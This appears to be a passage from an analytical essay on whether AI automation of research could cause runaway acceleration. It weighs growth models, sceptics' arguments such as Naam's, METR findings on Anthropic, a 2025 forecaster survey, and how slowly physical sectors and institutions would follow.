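In a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. As in the simpler Jones model, the infinity marks where the formula stops working, but the simulation shows that a small amount of automation in other sectors can be enough for growth to accelerate. Tasks that AI cannot do don't prevent this acceleration, provided that AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

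The measured returns to hardware research are among the highest for any technology, which makes sustained acceleration plausible. Forethought separately estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The three together are even more likely to sustain it.

The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Designing chips and building factories takes years, so a joint loop that includes them would speed up progress over years rather than months. Society would also have to keep building data centres and power plants during that time. Someone who expects the software loop to fade on fixed hardware can therefore still expect a large acceleration in the 2030s.

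### The sceptics

According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would produce more than a tenfold improvement in algorithms. In Davidson and Houlden's units, a tenfold improvement is one year of progress. If they are right, then even if AI made that improvement in a week, further progress would have to wait for more chips or some other outside input.

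Some evidence suggests that the return to labour on fixed hardware (r) could be well below 1. The transformer, the most valuable algorithm of the past decade, owes most of its benefit to growing training runs, so experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. When r is 0.6, the simulation produces 0.7 to 2.3 years of progress in a year, or a 5- to 200-fold improvement.

The 700-fold saving for GPT-2 shows that software can improve much more than tenfold at a fixed level of performance. However, researchers found those savings while the supply of chips for experiments was growing. So a tenfold limit seems too low for software improvement in general, but it is a reasonable guess for what a company could find quickly without new chips.

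Naam (2026) accepts that AI is improving itself and expects extremely rapid progress, but argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Each step forward takes exponentially more resources than the last, and companies may need better AI just to keep up the present pace.

Naam's figure implies that the product of the links in the loop is between 0.1 and 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate is 0.56, which would need to rise less than twofold to reach 1. Changing one assumption at a time gives values from 0.19 to 1.2, so Naam's result is possible but near the pessimistic end.

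His argument from diminishing returns also depends on the axes of the chart. The ECI is roughly a logarithm of effective compute, so progress appears to level off when ECI scores are plotted against spending. The same progress is exponential on a chart of effective compute. A loop can accelerate on either chart, so the flattening curve does not show that the loop must fade.

When Naam published this in September, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment of Anthropic has since weakened that point, although a doubling is still far from runaway acceleration.

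In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) added a comparison with real work inside companies. Extrapolating from ECI scores and METR's time horizon suggests that AI can complete tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's systems complete internally with 80% success, and 41 times as long as those Google's do. From June to October, the length of tasks OpenAI's systems completed internally also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predict.

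This is a serious problem for forecasts that rely on time horizons, including Tadepalli's estimate of how fast AI takes over research tasks. It matters less for forecasts that start from Anthropic's measured rate of progress, because Anthropic's models seem to have improved faster even though messy work holds AI back.

### Extrapolating the acceleration

Cotra argues that the acceleration at Anthropic could compound. If AI lets researchers do a year's work in a month, they will soon have better AI, which will speed them up further. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She considers METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

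The main reason for caution comes from her own calculation, in which the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. The extrapolation holds only if each gain in capability increases research effort by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, and we cannot yet tell from the published data whether it does.

Patel reaches a similar conclusion from AI's progress in mathematics. He thinks AI may match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months, and expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel notes that the models made this progress without being able to ask deep questions or invent new fields.

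Patel expects persistence and wide reading to be worth even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so a proof is often valuable mainly for the ideas it leads to. AI companies mostly care whether a method makes models better, not why, so these abilities may be enough. Patel's example is the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented it two years earlier, since many already knew about its central mechanism.

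The analogy works well for the supply of ideas but less well for testing them. An AI can check a proof with little compute, while a company has to train models, sometimes large ones, to find out whether an algorithm works. Agents may also run out of discoveries that mainly take persistence, as the apple-picking model predicts, unless finding them makes the next agents much better.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises a different objection. METR's findings are about the automation of AI research, and provide no evidence about whether an AI that is superhuman at AI research would quickly become superhuman at everything else. Many people who expect a slower takeoff already accept that AI research might be automated soon, so the findings give them no reason to abandon their view that progress in other fields will depend on data that can only come from working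 in those fields.

That objection seems right about the forecasts of general superintelligence in 2027. But it does not weaken the case for fast progress in AI research, or in other fields where computers can check the results.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) to estimate the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute. This meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration was most likely in post-training and unlikely in the supply of chips.

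They then made forecasts that assumed AI had reached certain abilities. If AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the experts would put the probability at 20.5% and the superforecasters at 18%. Success on day-long tasks would change their forecasts little, since many already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters would remain much more doubtful.

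With so few participants, a few different answers could shift the medians, and METR presents the survey only as a pilot. The superforecasters' 8% also deserves less weight now because superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

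Anthropic's acceleration does not settle the question, because METR's doubling and the pilot's threefold figure have different baseline periods. METR's baseline starts in spring 2024, when the public ECI had just begun to rise about 90% faster. If both estimates are right, and ECI points measure effective compute equally well throughout, Anthropic may be improving its models more than three times as fast as developers did before 2024.

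The 8% figure now looks too low, even though that pace would still have to last for two years. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by January 2027, so most of it is still to come. The pilot also measured effective compute by the economic value of models, as a panel of experts would judge it, and that value could grow more slowly than benchmark scores.

### Fast AI progress and a slower economy

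The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when both groups supposed that AI had accelerated threefold or tenfold. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI could do almost any intellectual work, which would change the world's use of energy. The superforecasters expected physical and technical barriers or human intervention to get in the way.

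A forecast of effective compute cannot settle this disagreement, because AI research happens almost entirely on computers, while other research often needs laboratories, patients or new factories. If a drug takes two years of design and analysis and eight years of testing, AI that does the design and analysis instantly makes development only 1.25 times as fast. To speed up development further, AI would have to shorten the tests or make them unnecessary.

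In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They reason that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does about as much of this thinking as people do, total research effort should grow far faster than it ever has.

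They expect the acceleration to be uneven, with mathematics, computer science and computational biology ahead of particle physics and drug development. Their argument is strongest for the first three fields. In particle physics and drug development, it depends on how far better ideas can replace slow experiments. The same question is unresolved in AI research, where experiments are easier to speed up.

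Institutions may be even slower. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to a world where technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Elections, court cases and safety reviews would take as long as they do now, while technology changed ten times as much.

The difference in speed can be dangerous. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads on its own, but people have to manufacture and administer each dose of vaccine. In computer security, attacks and defences can both be deployed quickly as software, so faster AI need not favour the attacker as much.
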